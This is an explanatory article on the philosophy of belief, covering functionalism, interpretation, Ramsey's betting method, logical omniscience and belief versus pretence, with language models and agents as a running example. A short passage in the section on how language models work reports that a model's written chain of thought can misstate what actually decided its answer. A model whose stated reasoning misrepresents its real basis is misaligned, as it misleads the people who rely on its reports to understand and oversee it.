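# Attributing beliefs from their role in practical reasoning, and whether AI systems believe or understand

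## Beliefs, their content and practical reasoning

In philosophy, a belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. People attribute beliefs to one another without examining anyone's brain, usually to explain or predict behaviour. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes such an attribution correct. One influential answer is that a state counts as a belief if it plays the role that beliefs play when someone works out how to act, whoever or whatever has the state. This answer has gained practical interest because language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now hold conversations, make plans and carry out long tasks on computers. Users routinely say that such a system "thinks" a file is missing or "believes" a date is wrong, and whether they are speaking literally depends on what a belief is.

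In everyday English, "I believe" often signals faith or doubt, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes in its entry on belief. Philosophers use "belief" without either connotation and apply it to mundane matters too, such as the belief that there is a mug on the desk. A person can have a belief without thinking about it. Philosophers call a belief occurrent while the person is thinking about it and standing, or dispositional, the rest of the time.

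### A driver, a bridge and a tunnel

A driver wants to reach town. The shortest way is over a bridge, and a longer road goes through a tunnel. She passes a sign that reads "Bridge closed" and takes the tunnel. We can explain her choice by saying that she wanted to reach town and believed that the bridge was closed.

The content of her belief is a proposition, which is what a declarative sentence expresses and which can be true or false. A sign in German with the same meaning would have given her the same proposition. Other people can have different attitudes to it. A ferry owner may hope that the bridge is closed, a commuter may fear it, and an engineer may doubt it. Believing, hoping, fearing and doubting are propositional attitudes, mental states directed at a proposition, and a full description of one has to give both the attitude and the content. Two beliefs can attribute the same property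 to the same thing and still differ in content. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, gives the example of someone who believes that Picasso was Spanish but has no such belief about the painter of *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon*, although Picasso painted it. Similarly, the driver may have no opinion on whether the oldest bridge in the county is closed, even if this is that bridge.

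Her reasoning about the route is practical reasoning: it ends in an action or an intention and not merely in a further belief. Written out, it might go like this:

- The bridge is closed.
- The tunnel also leads to town.
- So I'll take the tunnel.

The list does not include the driver's wish to reach town. Alvarez (2010), in *Reasons for Action and Practical Reasoning*, argues that premises such as "I want to reach town" do not usually figure in practical reasoning; the goal gives the reasoning its purpose. The list also does not include the word "believe". The driver reasons from the proposition that the bridge is closed, and it is an observer explaining her actions who says that she believes it.

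Philosophers disagree about what the conclusion of practical reasoning is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* sets out three candidates: a belief about what one ought to do, an intention, and the action itself. On the first view, the driver has finished reasoning once she has settled what she ought to do, and only has to act. Anscombe objected in *Intention* that this turns practical reasoning into ordinary reasoning with an "I ought to" at the end, as Small recounts in *The Practicality of Practical Inference*. Brunero's *The Conclusion of Practical Reasoning* describes a problem for the view that the conclusion is an action: if the car stalls before the turn, the driver's reasoning seems no worse for it. This dispute matters little for the question of belief, because the proposition about the bridge is a premise on all three accounts.

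The belief was also a conclusion from evidence before it was a premise for action. According to the sign, the bridge was closed, and such signs are usually right, so she concluded that it was closed. This inference is theoretical reasoning, which changes what a person believes, whereas practical reasoning changes what a person intends or does.

A state that filled only one of these places would be an odd sort of belief. One driver might read a sign saying the bridge is closed and be able to recite it, though her choice of route would never depend on it. Another might always take the tunnel out of habit, whatever the signs said. The first has registered some words, and the second acts as if the bridge were closed, but neither is a clear case of believing that it is.

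The belief also differs from the intention it leads to. If the driver learns that the bridge is open, she has reason to give up the belief that it is closed. If she notices that she is not yet in the tunnel, she has no reason to give up the intention to go through it, and she drives on until the world matches her intention. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

### Functional role

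The functional role of a state is what typically produces it, what it does together with other states, and what behaviour it leads to. For belief, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) lists four causal relations that philosophers have often treated as characteristic. With the driver filled in, they run roughly as follows:

- Thinking over other beliefs from which a proposition plainly follows typically causes belief in that proposition. She believes that the bridge closes in high wind and that the wind is high, and concludes that it is closed.
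- Attending to something in good viewing conditions typically causes the belief that it is as it looks. She sees a barrier across the road.
- Believing that an action would bring about some outcome, together with wanting that outcome and having no stronger contrary desire, typically causes an intention to act. She decides on the tunnel.
- Believing something typically leads to saying so, when conditions favour sincerity. Her passenger asks about the bridge, and she says it's closed.

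Functionalism is the view that a state is a belief because it has a role of this kind, whatever it is made of. The usual comparison is with a hard drive, which can be plastic or steel and can use magnetic tape or lasers. It counts as a hard drive because a computer can put it into a state with one prompt and get the right output back with another. By the same reasoning, a brain, a Martian's insides and a computer could all contain beliefs.

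Functionalism removes one quick argument against machine belief, that silicon is the wrong material, but it doesn't supply an argument in favour. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *AI Wellbeing*, functionalism doesn't settle whether an artificial system has beliefs until someone specifies the role a belief must play. A machine may fit a role drawn from common sense, but if the role is drawn from the detailed psychology of human beings, as in psychofunctionalism, nothing built very differently from a human might fit it.

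Specifying the role is harder than the list suggests, because a belief alone doesn't lead to any particular behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of Gene, who believes that it will rain but takes no raincoat because he enjoys singing in the rain. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, therefore defined belief and desire in terms of each other. On his account, someone desires an outcome if she is disposed to act in ways that would probably bring it about if her beliefs were true. She believes a proposition if she is disposed to act in ways that would probably satisfy her desires if that proposition and her other beliefs were true.

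Each half of that definition mentions the other, which looks circular. David Lewis, building on a device of Frank Ramsey's, showed how to define the whole set of states at once. One writes all the generalisations about them as a single long sentence, replaces each mental term with a variable, and says that there are states related in this way. In a toy version for the driver, there are states *x*, *y* and *z* such that light from a "closed" sign tends to cause *x*, *x* together with *y* tends to cause *z*, and *z* tends to cause turning into the tunnel. No mental terms remain, and *x*, *y* and *z* are her belief, her desire and her intention. Many other states would also fit these three clauses, so the real sentence would have to be much longer. Decision theorists have studied formally how far a person's choices can fix beliefs and desires together.

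### Three views of what believing is

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as someone who believes it typically does. The driver is disposed to avoid the bridge, tell others it is closed, be surprised if a bus comes across it, and conclude that the bakery on the far side will be quiet today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the view's appeal with Rudolfo, an alien who arrives by spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a party activist. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is in his head. For a dispositionalist, the evidence that a system believes something is how it responds across a wide range of situations, including ones that have not yet come up. Many current versions also count private reactions, such as feeling surprise or silently drawing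 a conclusion, which helps them account for the belief of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. On Eric Schwitzgebel's version, which includes conscious experiences among the dispositions, a being with only some of the relevant dispositions is a borderline case of a believer.

Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that best make rational sense of its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote Goldstein and Lederman's formulation, on which a system has particular beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Daniel Dennett, the view's best-known defender, distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do: from physics, from what it is designed to do, and from what it would be rational for it to do given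 its beliefs and desires. He called the last the intentional stance. Physics can predict where a falling diver will enter the water, but the intentional stance can help us predict which road a driver will take, where physics is no practical help. The evidence for beliefs and desires is therefore predictive success, especially success that the other two methods can't match as simply. Donald Davidson's version starts with an interpreter who knows nothing of a speaker's language and must work out meanings and beliefs together. Dennett and Davidson both accepted that two incompatible interpretations may fit equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is right.

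Representationalists hold that believing the bridge is closed requires an internal state that represents the bridge as closed and plays the right causal role, for instance by being available for inference and for deciding how to get what one wants. Some philosophers speak metaphorically of a "belief box". They differ about what the internal state is like. Jerry Fodor argued for sentences in an inner language of thought, others prefer something closer to a map, and Fred Dretske began from internal states whose function is to track features of the world. Representationalists treat appropriate behaviour as evidence of belief, but not as sufficient for it. To settle the question, they would need evidence about which internal states carry the information and what effects follow when those states change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind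 accept the bulk of this picture.

Each of the three views can take a functionalist form, so functionalism is not a fourth competitor. These forms differ in how much of a state's role they count as making it a belief. A dispositionalist can be read as a functionalist who holds that only a state's effects make it a belief. On that reading, the road sign explains how the driver came to have her belief but is not part of what makes it a belief.

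### Whether, which and how anyone could tell

Arguments about machine belief often conflate three questions: whether a system has beliefs at all, which propositions it believes, and how an observer could find out. Answering one need not answer the others. Dennett was willing to treat a thermostat as a very simple believer. But, as Frankish stresses, he did not think anyone should credit it with beliefs about rooms or temperatures, because it can't tell those things from others. The same device would do the same thing if it were fitted to a tank or an oven. At most it believes that something is too something. So one can grant that the thermostat has beliefs and still be able to say almost nothing about what it believes.

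The second question also arises for the driver, in a more ordinary form. Nobody doubts that she has beliefs, but a watcher who sees only that she took the tunnel can't tell whether she thinks the bridge is closed, jammed, or subject to a toll. With suitable desires, each of those beliefs would lead her to take the tunnel. To tell them apart, the watcher needs to know more, such as what she does when someone offers to pay the toll, or what she tells a friend on a bicycle. With language models the difficulty is in a sense reversed. They produce English sentences, so a candidate content is always available, but it is hard to tell whether anything in the system believes it.

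The third question stays separate even for interpretationists, who tie believing closely to what an interpreter could work out. An ideal interpreter who knew everything a system would do could find out more than an actual observer has learned from watching it for an afternoon.

### How language models and agents work

A language model is a neural network, made up of many simple numerical operations arranged in layers. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimates which token comes next. Given "The bridge is closed, so she took the", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, presumably a high one to "tunnel" and a very low one to "banana". A program picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, repeating these steps to produce sentences and pages.

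The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part affects the next. Developers set these weights by training the network in two phases. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across a vast body of text, often trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in response to its errors. The resulting system is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. In posttraining, developers train it further on examples of good responses and on people's rankings of its answers. The conclusion that such a system only predicts tokens, and therefore cannot reason, is a mistake that Millière and Buckner (2026) call the redescription fallacy in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. It leaves out posttraining and treats the objective that shaped the system as a full account of what the system does. Rejecting that conclusion does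 not settle whether the system has beliefs.

A finished model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while someone uses it. The text changes, and so do the activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes that text. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), suggest a parallel with human belief, in which weights would store something like standing beliefs and activations would hold something like occurrent ones. If a user types that the bridge is closed, the model's later answers in that conversation can take account of it, though no weight has changed, and a new conversation starts without that information. An instance is a model together with the text of one particular conversation or task.

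Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these reasoning systems have become mainstream and do substantially better on hard mathematics, coding and science. The model generates this written reasoning, or chain of thought, in the same way as its other text. Because the reasoning goes back in as input, it can serve as a scratchpad for problems that take more steps than the network can manage in one pass. It need not be an accurate record of the model's premises and conclusions, even though it looks like one. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warns of this in its title. For example, a model may write "the bridge is closed, so the tunnel is best" when something else in the prompt decided the route. Millière and Buckner also report evidence that the logical validity of the written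 steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct.

An agent is a language model inside a program that carries out commands the model writes in a set format, such as searching the web, opening a file or running some code. The program adds each result to the text, and the model continues from there, often for many rounds. Coding agents, for example, split a task into parts, edit files, run tests and revise the plan when a test fails.

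Some agents also keep written memories. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a group of agents from 2023 that live in a simulated town called Smallville. The program records each agent's observations as English sentences, has the model score them for importance, and feeds the relevant ones back to the model when the agent plans its day. One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party and invited other residents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the best candidates for beliefs in such agents are the sentences in the memory file, because they come from observation and shape what the agent does.

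An AI agent could take the driver's place. Asked to book the quickest trip to town, it queries a traffic service, receives a reply that the bridge is closed, and books a route through the tunnel. An investigator can read the reply, the agent's written reasoning and the booking as plain text, but the processing that connects them takes place in the model's activations.

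## Working out beliefs from choices

*Mental Content and Linguistic Form* (Stalnaker 1990) gives the example of Angus, who is in Edinburgh and wants to visit either London or Liverpool. He doesn't care which, but he wants to travel as few miles as possible, and he goes to Liverpool. Angus evidently believes that Liverpool is closer, and he would believe it whether he stored the information as a sentence or as a mental map. But we can infer this belief from his trip only if we know what he wants. If he had wanted the longest possible journey, the same trip would have suggested that he thought Liverpool was farther away.

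*Inquiry* (Stalnaker 1984) defines belief and desire in terms of each other. A person's belief shows in actions that would serve her desires if the belief were true, and her desire shows in actions that would fulfil it if her beliefs were true. An observer who knows her desires can therefore work out her beliefs from her actions, and one who knows her beliefs can work out her desires. An observer who knows neither can't determine them from her actions alone, because different combinations of belief and desire would fit the same actions.

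### Ramsey's method

In "Truth and Probability" (1926), Frank Ramsey described a way to use a person's preferences to measure both how strongly they believe things and how much they value different outcomes. He assumed that people choose the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the person's degree of belief that it will come about.

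The method starts from what Ramsey called an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth or falsity makes no difference in itself to how much the person values anything. "Ethically" doesn't refer to morality here. The proposition that a coin will land heads is a plausible example, if the person doesn't care how coins land. The method then has three steps.

1. *Find a neutral proposition that the person believes to degree one half.* Suppose the driver would rather spend this evening at the opera than at home. Offer her a choice between "opera if heads, home if tails" and "home if heads, opera if tails". If she is indifferent, she must think heads and tails equally likely. Write *A* and *B* for the values of the two evenings and *x* for her degree of belief in heads. Indifference means that *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* = *xB* + (1 − *x*)*A*, which simplifies to (2*x* − 1)(*A* − *B*) = 0. Since *A*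 and *B* differ, *x* is 0.5. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out, this presupposes that her degrees of belief in a proposition and in its negation add up to 1.
2. *Use the coin to build a scale of value.* Call the opera 1 and the evening at home 0. If she is indifferent between a certain dinner with friends and a coin toss between opera and home, the dinner is worth 0.5. Something she values exactly as much as a coin toss between the dinner and home is worth 0.25, and so on, as finely as anyone likes. The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on the Celsius scale.
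3. *Use the scale to measure other beliefs.* Offer her "opera tonight if the bridge will be closed tomorrow, home tonight otherwise". If she values this exactly as much as a certain outcome worth 0.7, her degree of belief that the bridge will be closed is 0.7.

A pattern of preferences yields a person's degrees of belief without anyone having to ask her about them. This requires a strong assumption about her rationality. It also assumes that something is ethically neutral for her, which philosophers have often doubted.

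### What one bet shows

Once values have a scale, even a single bet carries some information. Suppose a bet gains *r* if *p* is true and loses 1 if *p* is false, and that turning it down changes nothing. Someone who believes *p* to degree *P* has an expected gain of

*P* × *r* − (1 − *P*) × 1 = *P*(*r* + 1) − 1.

This is above zero exactly when *P* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). At even stakes, where *r* is 1, the bet is worth taking if *P* is above one half. If the bet gains three times what it risks, *P* only has to exceed a quarter, and if it gains a ninth of what it risks, *P* has to exceed nine tenths. Accepting a bet therefore puts a lower limit on someone's degree of belief, and refusing one puts an upper limit on it. An observer can narrow the range by varying *r*. Researchers have now tried this with language models.

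The driver's choice of route is also a bet. Suppose the bridge gets her to town in 20 minutes if it is open and 80 if it is closed, because she has to turn back, while the tunnel takes 40 minutes either way. Compared with trying the bridge, taking the tunnel saves her 40 minutes if the bridge is closed and loses her 20 if it is open, so *r* is 2 and the threshold is one third. If time is all she cares about, taking the tunnel shows only that her degree of belief that the bridge is closed is above one third. She may still think it is probably open. Her choosing a slower tunnel would be stronger evidence. If the tunnel took 75 minutes, choosing it would make sense only if her degree of belief were above 11/12.

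### Two agents who make the same choices

The threshold rule assumes that a unit of gain matters as much when *p* is true as when it is false. This assumption can be wrong without any betting behaviour revealing it.

Let *p* be the proposition that the bridge is closed tonight. Anna believes it to degree 0.5, and a pound is worth the same to her either way. Ben believes it to degree 0.25. But if the bridge is closed he will be stranded and will need cash for a hotel, so every pound he wins or loses then counts three times as much. Now take any bet that pays *a* pounds if *p* is true and *b* pounds if it is false, with losses as negative numbers. Its expected value is

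- for Anna, 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*;
- for Ben, 0.25 × 3*a* + 0.75*b* = 0.75*a* + 0.75*b*.

Ben's figure is always one and a half times Anna's, whatever the bet:

| If the bridge is closed | If it is open | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| win £1 | lose £1 | 0 | 0 |
| win £2 | lose £1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| win £1 | lose £2 | −0.5 | −0.75 |

Multiplying everything by 1.5 doesn't change any ranking, so Anna and Ben accept and refuse the same bets and agree about which of any two is better. An observer who applied the threshold rule to Ben would conclude that his degree of belief was 0.5, when it is actually 0.25.

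For any degree of belief in *p* strictly between 0 and 1, some pair of value scales would produce Anna's choices. This is because, for each outcome, we can learn from a person's bets on *p* only the product of their degree of belief in that outcome and how much a pound would matter to them if it happened. Offering more bets, or bigger ones, doesn't help.

Ramsey could have replied that the outcomes in his theory are complete ways the world might be, so "ten pounds with the bridge closed" and "ten pounds with the bridge open" are different prizes. An observer could then use a coin to compare how much Ben values them. But she would have to offer him a gamble in which the coin decides whether the bridge is closed, and no observer can do that. She could ask him to imagine the gamble, but then she would be relying on his answers as well as his choices.

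Donald Davidson had a different objection, which Hattiangadi and Stefánsson report in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*. An experimenter has to describe the gambles in a language the person already understands, so he thought the method was useless to someone who doesn't yet know what the person's words mean. Davidson and David Lewis were more impressed by Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which needs no special gambles. Ethan Bolker proved for this theory that degrees of belief and desire can be found to fit a person's preferences among propositions if those preferences meet certain conditions. However, more than one set of degrees of belief will usually fit, unless there is no limit to how good or how bad things could be for the person.

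### When the agent may be irrational

Anna and Ben both maximise expected value, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered an observer who can't assume that an agent does this. They divided the agent into a reward function, which gives a number to every action in every situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases. The observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

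Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line. Pick a reward function, and pair it with a planner that produces the observed behaviour no matter what reward function it receives. For the driver, here are four pairs that all fit:

- She wants to reach town and plans sensibly.
- She wants nothing at all, and her planner sends her through the tunnel anyway.
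- What she wants, at every moment, is to do exactly what she does at that moment.
- She wants to stay away from town, and she plans so perversely that she always does the worst thing for that purpose.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't favour the sensible pair. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the behaviour. The second and third pairs contain hardly anything else, so they are close to the shortest possible. The fourth is the first with both halves reversed, which takes only a few more instructions, so it is about as simple as the first.

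They also argued that the sensible pair is probably much more complex than the empty ones. A realistic planner for a human would have to specify, for instance, how much the last digits of someone's social security number can affect what she will pay for chocolate, and why they affect what she will pay for wine less. This part is a conjecture, and every measure of program length depends on the choice of programming language. But the result about reversed pairs is enough to defeat an appeal to simplicity.

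The theorem is about wants, but it affects beliefs too. An agent's false beliefs would be part of the planner, so an observer who leaves the planner open also leaves open what the agent believes. Yet people constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation. The observer in the theorem sees only behaviour. If she could also trace how the driver's brain produced the driver's choices, she might find that a change in the driver's goals changed the route, which would count against a planner that ignores goals.

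### What interpreters add

Stalnaker added a requirement about a belief's causes to the paired definitions, as Stanley explains in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*. Someone who believes *p* must be in a state that, under optimal conditions, she would be in only if *p* were true, and because it was true. A tree's rings indicate its age in a similar way. The state is a belief because of its connection to action, while its causes give it a definite content. The driver's state counts as a belief about the bridge partly because, under optimal conditions, closed bridges cause it. The requirement also helps with Ben. If his degree of belief came from records showing that the bridge closes one night in four, 0.25 is a better guess than 0.5, whatever his bets look like. Applying the requirement means specifying which conditions are optimal, which Stalnaker treats as an empirical question about each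 kind of believer.

Davidson approached the problem through language. An interpreter who hears a stranger say "Es regnet" can often tell that he holds the sentence true. But he holds it true because of both what it means and what he believes about the weather, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) compares this to decision theory, where a choice depends on both belief and desire. His solution is the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the stranger is mostly right, as she sees it, about the things around him. If he says "Es regnet" when it is raining and not otherwise, she can take the sentence to mean that it is raining and credit him with believing it.

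Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, set the problem up on a grander scale. Someone knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the particles and the fields, and nothing at all about his mind. What do those facts settle about what Karl believes, wants and means? Lewis proposed six constraints on an answer. His version of charity improves on the simple one by allowing for understandable mistakes. The interpreter should not just assign her own beliefs to Karl. She should assign the beliefs that her way of learning from evidence would have given her if she had had Karl's life, and the desires that her basic values would have led to if she had had his beliefs. Even this holds only approximately, because Karl's upbringing may have taught him to generalise hastily or to like raw eel. The remaining five constraints are these:

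- *Rationalization.* Karl's beliefs and desires should provide good reasons for what his body does. Of the things he could do, the one he does should have the highest expected value.
- *Truthfulness.* If "Ionlay!" in his language means that a lion is present, he should want not to say it unless there is a lion, and he should expect other speakers to want the same.
- *Generativity.* The meanings of his sentences should follow from a finite and preferably fairly simple set of rules.
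- *Manifestation.* Unless he has some reason for deception or secrecy, the sentences he could be brought to utter should normally express things he strongly believes.
- *Triangle.* His beliefs and desires should come out the same whether the interpreter states them in his language or in her own.

Anna's and Ben's bets show that the rationalization principle can't distinguish between them on its own, but the other constraints can. If Ben says that the bridge is probably open, manifestation counts against attributing a credence of 0.5 to him. If he has no money and nowhere to sleep on this side of the river, charity gives the interpreter a reason to think that a pound would matter more to him with the bridge closed, since it would matter more to her in his position.

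Lewis later added a restriction on contents themselves. He did so because, as Stalnaker (2004) explains in *Lewis on Intentionality*, almost any consistent set of sentences comes out true on some reading if words can stand for any collection of things. Lewis therefore ruled out readings that use highly artificial properties. Suppose a bridge is "clopen" if it is closed before 2100 or open after it. All the driver's choices so far fit the belief that the bridge is closed and the belief that it is clopen equally well, but Lewis's restriction favours "closed". She does not need to have heard of the restriction or to accept it, because it limits which interpretations are correct and isn't another belief of hers that needs interpreting.

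Daniel Dennett asked much less of an interpreter. In his *Intentional Systems* (1971), a thing is an intentional system if people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Even a thermostat qualifies, as the London Review of Books' *Dennett’s Ark* notes. But an interpreter should not ascribe richer content than her predictions need, which is why he would not credit the thermostat with beliefs about rooms. If the device also had a camera that picked out shivering people, a way to order fuel and a choice of heaters to repair, fewer alternative interpretations would fit what it does, and an interpreter would need to mention rooms and cold to predict its behaviour.

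By the same rule, we can credit the driver with believing that the bridge is closed, and not just that something is wrong with it, only because she does much more than take the tunnel. For example, she phones the council to ask when the bridge will reopen.

### Discovering content or stipulating it

All these additions narrow the range of possible interpretations, but they leave open whether an interpreter who uses them discovers what someone already believed or decides what counts as that person's belief.

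Lewis thought that working out what someone believes is a matter of discovery. He presupposed that two physically identical Karls could not differ in their beliefs, and he asked how the physical facts settle the mental ones. On his account, the constraints on interpretation come from the common-sense theory of persons, which defines what "belief" and "desire" mean. Applying them would then be no more arbitrary than using the definition of a triangle to pick out triangles. If the constraints leave open what Karl believes, no further fact settles it, and his belief is to that extent indeterminate.

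The weak point is charity. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that three charitable interpreters who start from different evidence and different desires of their own will interpret the same woman in three different ways. Lewis anticipated a version of this objection. He answered the complaint that the standard is "only our opinion" by asking, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" That is a fair reply to anyone who wants the interpreter to drop her own standards, but it doesn't show that her conclusion is a fact about Karl alone, since a neighbour with different standards would have reached a different one.

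Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that decision theory, in its existing forms, can't supply a more neutral standard, even though its conditions don't mention the interpreter's opinions. Either it allows several interpretations, or it applies only to agents more orderly than ordinary people, or it needs information that someone who knew only the physical facts could not have. Also, being able to represent a person as having certain degrees of belief doesn't establish that the person has them. Many economists are content with the representation, but Lewis wanted to know what Karl really believes, so he had to hold that fitting the theory is part of what believing is. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey gave up reading his numerical degrees of belief as psychological measurements and treated them as a condition of consistency on the theory that people maximise expected utility.

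Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On one, whether someone has a belief is like whether she has a virus, which is an objective matter about her insides. On the other, it is like whether she has style, which depends partly on who is judging. Dennett drew on both, holding that beliefs are perfectly objective but that only someone who adopts the intentional stance can see them. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement on Earth from physics. They are still baffled when a human overhears one phone call about a guest for dinner and correctly predicts that a car will pull up with two people in it, because the human has used a real pattern that they missed. This is a good argument that beliefs are more than a convenience, but it doesn't show that there is only one such pattern, and Dennett accepted that sometimes there may be two.

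The answer probably differs from one addition to the next. An interpreter can investigate Ben's poverty and the record of bridge closures, which could turn out to favour 0.5 after all, so she is discovering something when she relies on them. But if a driver who hates town and always plans perversely is physically identical to an ordinary driver, no investigation could expose her, and charity excludes her without evidence. One can defend this exclusion as part of what we mean by "want", but no observation supports it.

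Interpretation is also riskier when the subject isn't human. Lewis claimed only that almost every human being has some system of beliefs and desires that fits the constraints, and he thought this so well confirmed that we take it for granted. We can't take for granted that a language model learns from evidence the way its interpreters do, or that it has basic values like theirs. An interpreter who assumes both will tend to find humanlike beliefs, partly as a result of those assumptions.

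### The problem of necessary truths

Even when a person's desires and value scales are fixed, it seems we can't tell some plainly different beliefs apart from her actions. Stalnaker identified the content of a belief with the set of possible worlds, or ways things might have been, in which the belief is true. He did so because of the role belief plays in action. When the driver deliberates, it matters which possibilities she takes to be open, such as the bridge being closed or the road being icy, but how she represents them to herself makes no difference to what it would be sensible to do.

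Mathematics is a problem for the view that a belief's content is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Seventeen is prime in every possible world, and the angles of a Euclidean triangle add up to 180 degrees in every possible world. On this view, these two theorems and all others have the same content, the set of all possible worlds, so anyone who believes one theorem believes them all.

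Speaks (2007), in *Stalnaker’s theory of belief ascriptions*, shows that Stalnaker's theory implies that people believe every necessary consequence of everything they believe. Suppose *q* follows necessarily from *p*. Then "*p*" and "*p* and *q*" are true in exactly the same worlds, so anyone who believes the first believes the second. Anyone who believes "*p* and *q*" presumably believes *q*. Since every proposition follows from a necessary falsehood, anyone who made a mistake in arithmetic would believe everything.

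The same difficulty arises when we infer beliefs from bets. Degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability give every necessary truth a value of 1. Since 5,801 is prime, a coherent bettor would stake any sum, at any odds, on its being prime, but most sensible people would want to check first.

Stalnaker replies that someone who seems ignorant of a mathematical truth really lacks information about a representation. Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, gives the example of Ola, who doesn't seem to know that 5,801 is prime. On Stalnaker's account, Ola doesn't know that the sentence "5,801 is prime" expresses the necessary truth. This fact is contingent, because the sentence could have meant something else. There are possible worlds in which it doesn't hold, so Ola can be ignorant of it. On this account, someone who hesitates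 over the bet is unsure whether the sentence expresses the necessary truth.

An example from Stalnaker makes it less odd to say that arithmetic is about sentences. Imagine English speakers who count in base eight, so that their "ten" means eight and their "one hundred" means sixty-four. A child there believes what she would express as "twenty-six times one hundred equals twenty-six hundred". In our notation that is 22 × 64 = 1,408. Yet it seems wrong to say that the child believes that twenty-two times sixty-four is fourteen hundred and eight, because what is obvious to her depends on how she writes the numbers. One objection is that people with quite different notations can share a mathematical belief. The ancient Greeks believed that the square root of two is irrational, though they had no beliefs about our symbols. Stalnaker suggests that their notation and ours have a structure in common,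 and that the shared belief concerns representations with that structure. Nuffer (2009), in *Stalnaker on Mathematical Information*, argues that this does not avoid the objection from translation.

A harder problem is that information about sentences can follow from things people know. Suppose Ola knows that each of a few axioms expresses a necessary truth, and that anything derivable from them does too. Whether a given sentence is derivable from them is a matter of necessity, so on Stalnaker's view she automatically knows whether it is. It follows that she knows of each theorem that it expresses a necessary truth, but the reply was supposed to allow for her not knowing this.

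Stalnaker answers that a mind can be divided into several belief states, each guiding different tasks, that the person has not put together. Someone stuck on a crossword may be unable to think of a six-letter word ending in "mt", yet say yes at once when asked whether "dreamt" is one. On this view, deduction consists in joining these states. Soysal accepts that people are often divided in this way but doubts that this explains every case. Ola could have both axioms in mind, for the same task, and still not see what follows from them. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* likewise concludes that the combined reply fails, even granting that minds are often divided.

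Soysal responds by keeping contents as sets of worlds and adding that believing a mathematical truth requires the computational ability to access the relevant information about sentences. This stays close to the idea that beliefs guide action, since Ola can't act on the fact that 5,801 is prime if she has no way of working it out. Other philosophers give up sets of worlds and distinguish contents more finely, for example by what follows from a claim and what it rules out.

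## What separates belief from supposition, pretence and acceptance

An ambulance service is holding a flood drill. The organisers tell a driver to treat the bridge as closed, although she can see traffic crossing it, and she takes the tunnel. She radios the depot that the bridge is closed and sends a colleague round by the longer road. Like the driver who saw the sign, she reasons from the premises that the bridge is closed and that the tunnel also leads to town. But she doesn't believe that the bridge is closed. If her son phoned to ask for the quickest way home, she would tell him to take the bridge.

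We can easily keep the link between belief and action here by saying that she wants to follow the rules of the drill and believes that, under those rules, the bridge counts as closed. That desire and belief explain her action in the usual way, so we needn't credit her with any belief-like state about a closed bridge. This explanation works well for a drill, where people follow instructions deliberately, but the philosopher David Velleman thought it fails for a child's game.

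### Whether imagining can motivate

In "On the Aim of Belief" (2000), Velleman argued against the view that a state is a belief simply because of what it disposes someone to do. O’Brien (2005), in *Imagination and the motivational view of belief*, sets out his reasoning in roughly these steps:

1. Supposing, assuming and imagining that something is so are ways of regarding it as true, as believing it is.
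2. To regard something as true is to represent it in a way that disposes one to behave as if it were true.
3. So suppositions and imaginings dispose people to behave as if they were true, just as beliefs do.
4. So what a belief disposes someone to do can't be what makes it a belief.

Velleman's main example is a child pretending to be an elephant. She imagines having a trunk, wishes for a drink, and swings her arm towards a chair that stands in for a pail of water. According to a Harvard course handout, *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), Velleman had three objections to explaining this by a belief that elephants drink like this and a desire to behave like one. The explanation makes the child "depressingly unchildlike", because she stages an appearance without entering into the game. It doesn't account for how children invent new ways of pretending. It also gets development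 backwards, since children are worse than adults at telling fact from fiction but usually better at pretending.

Velleman also borrowed Hume's case of a man hanging at a great height in a metal cage. The man knows the cage is secure but clings to the bars anyway. Velleman thought that imagining a fall moves the man in the same way as believing that he is about to fall.

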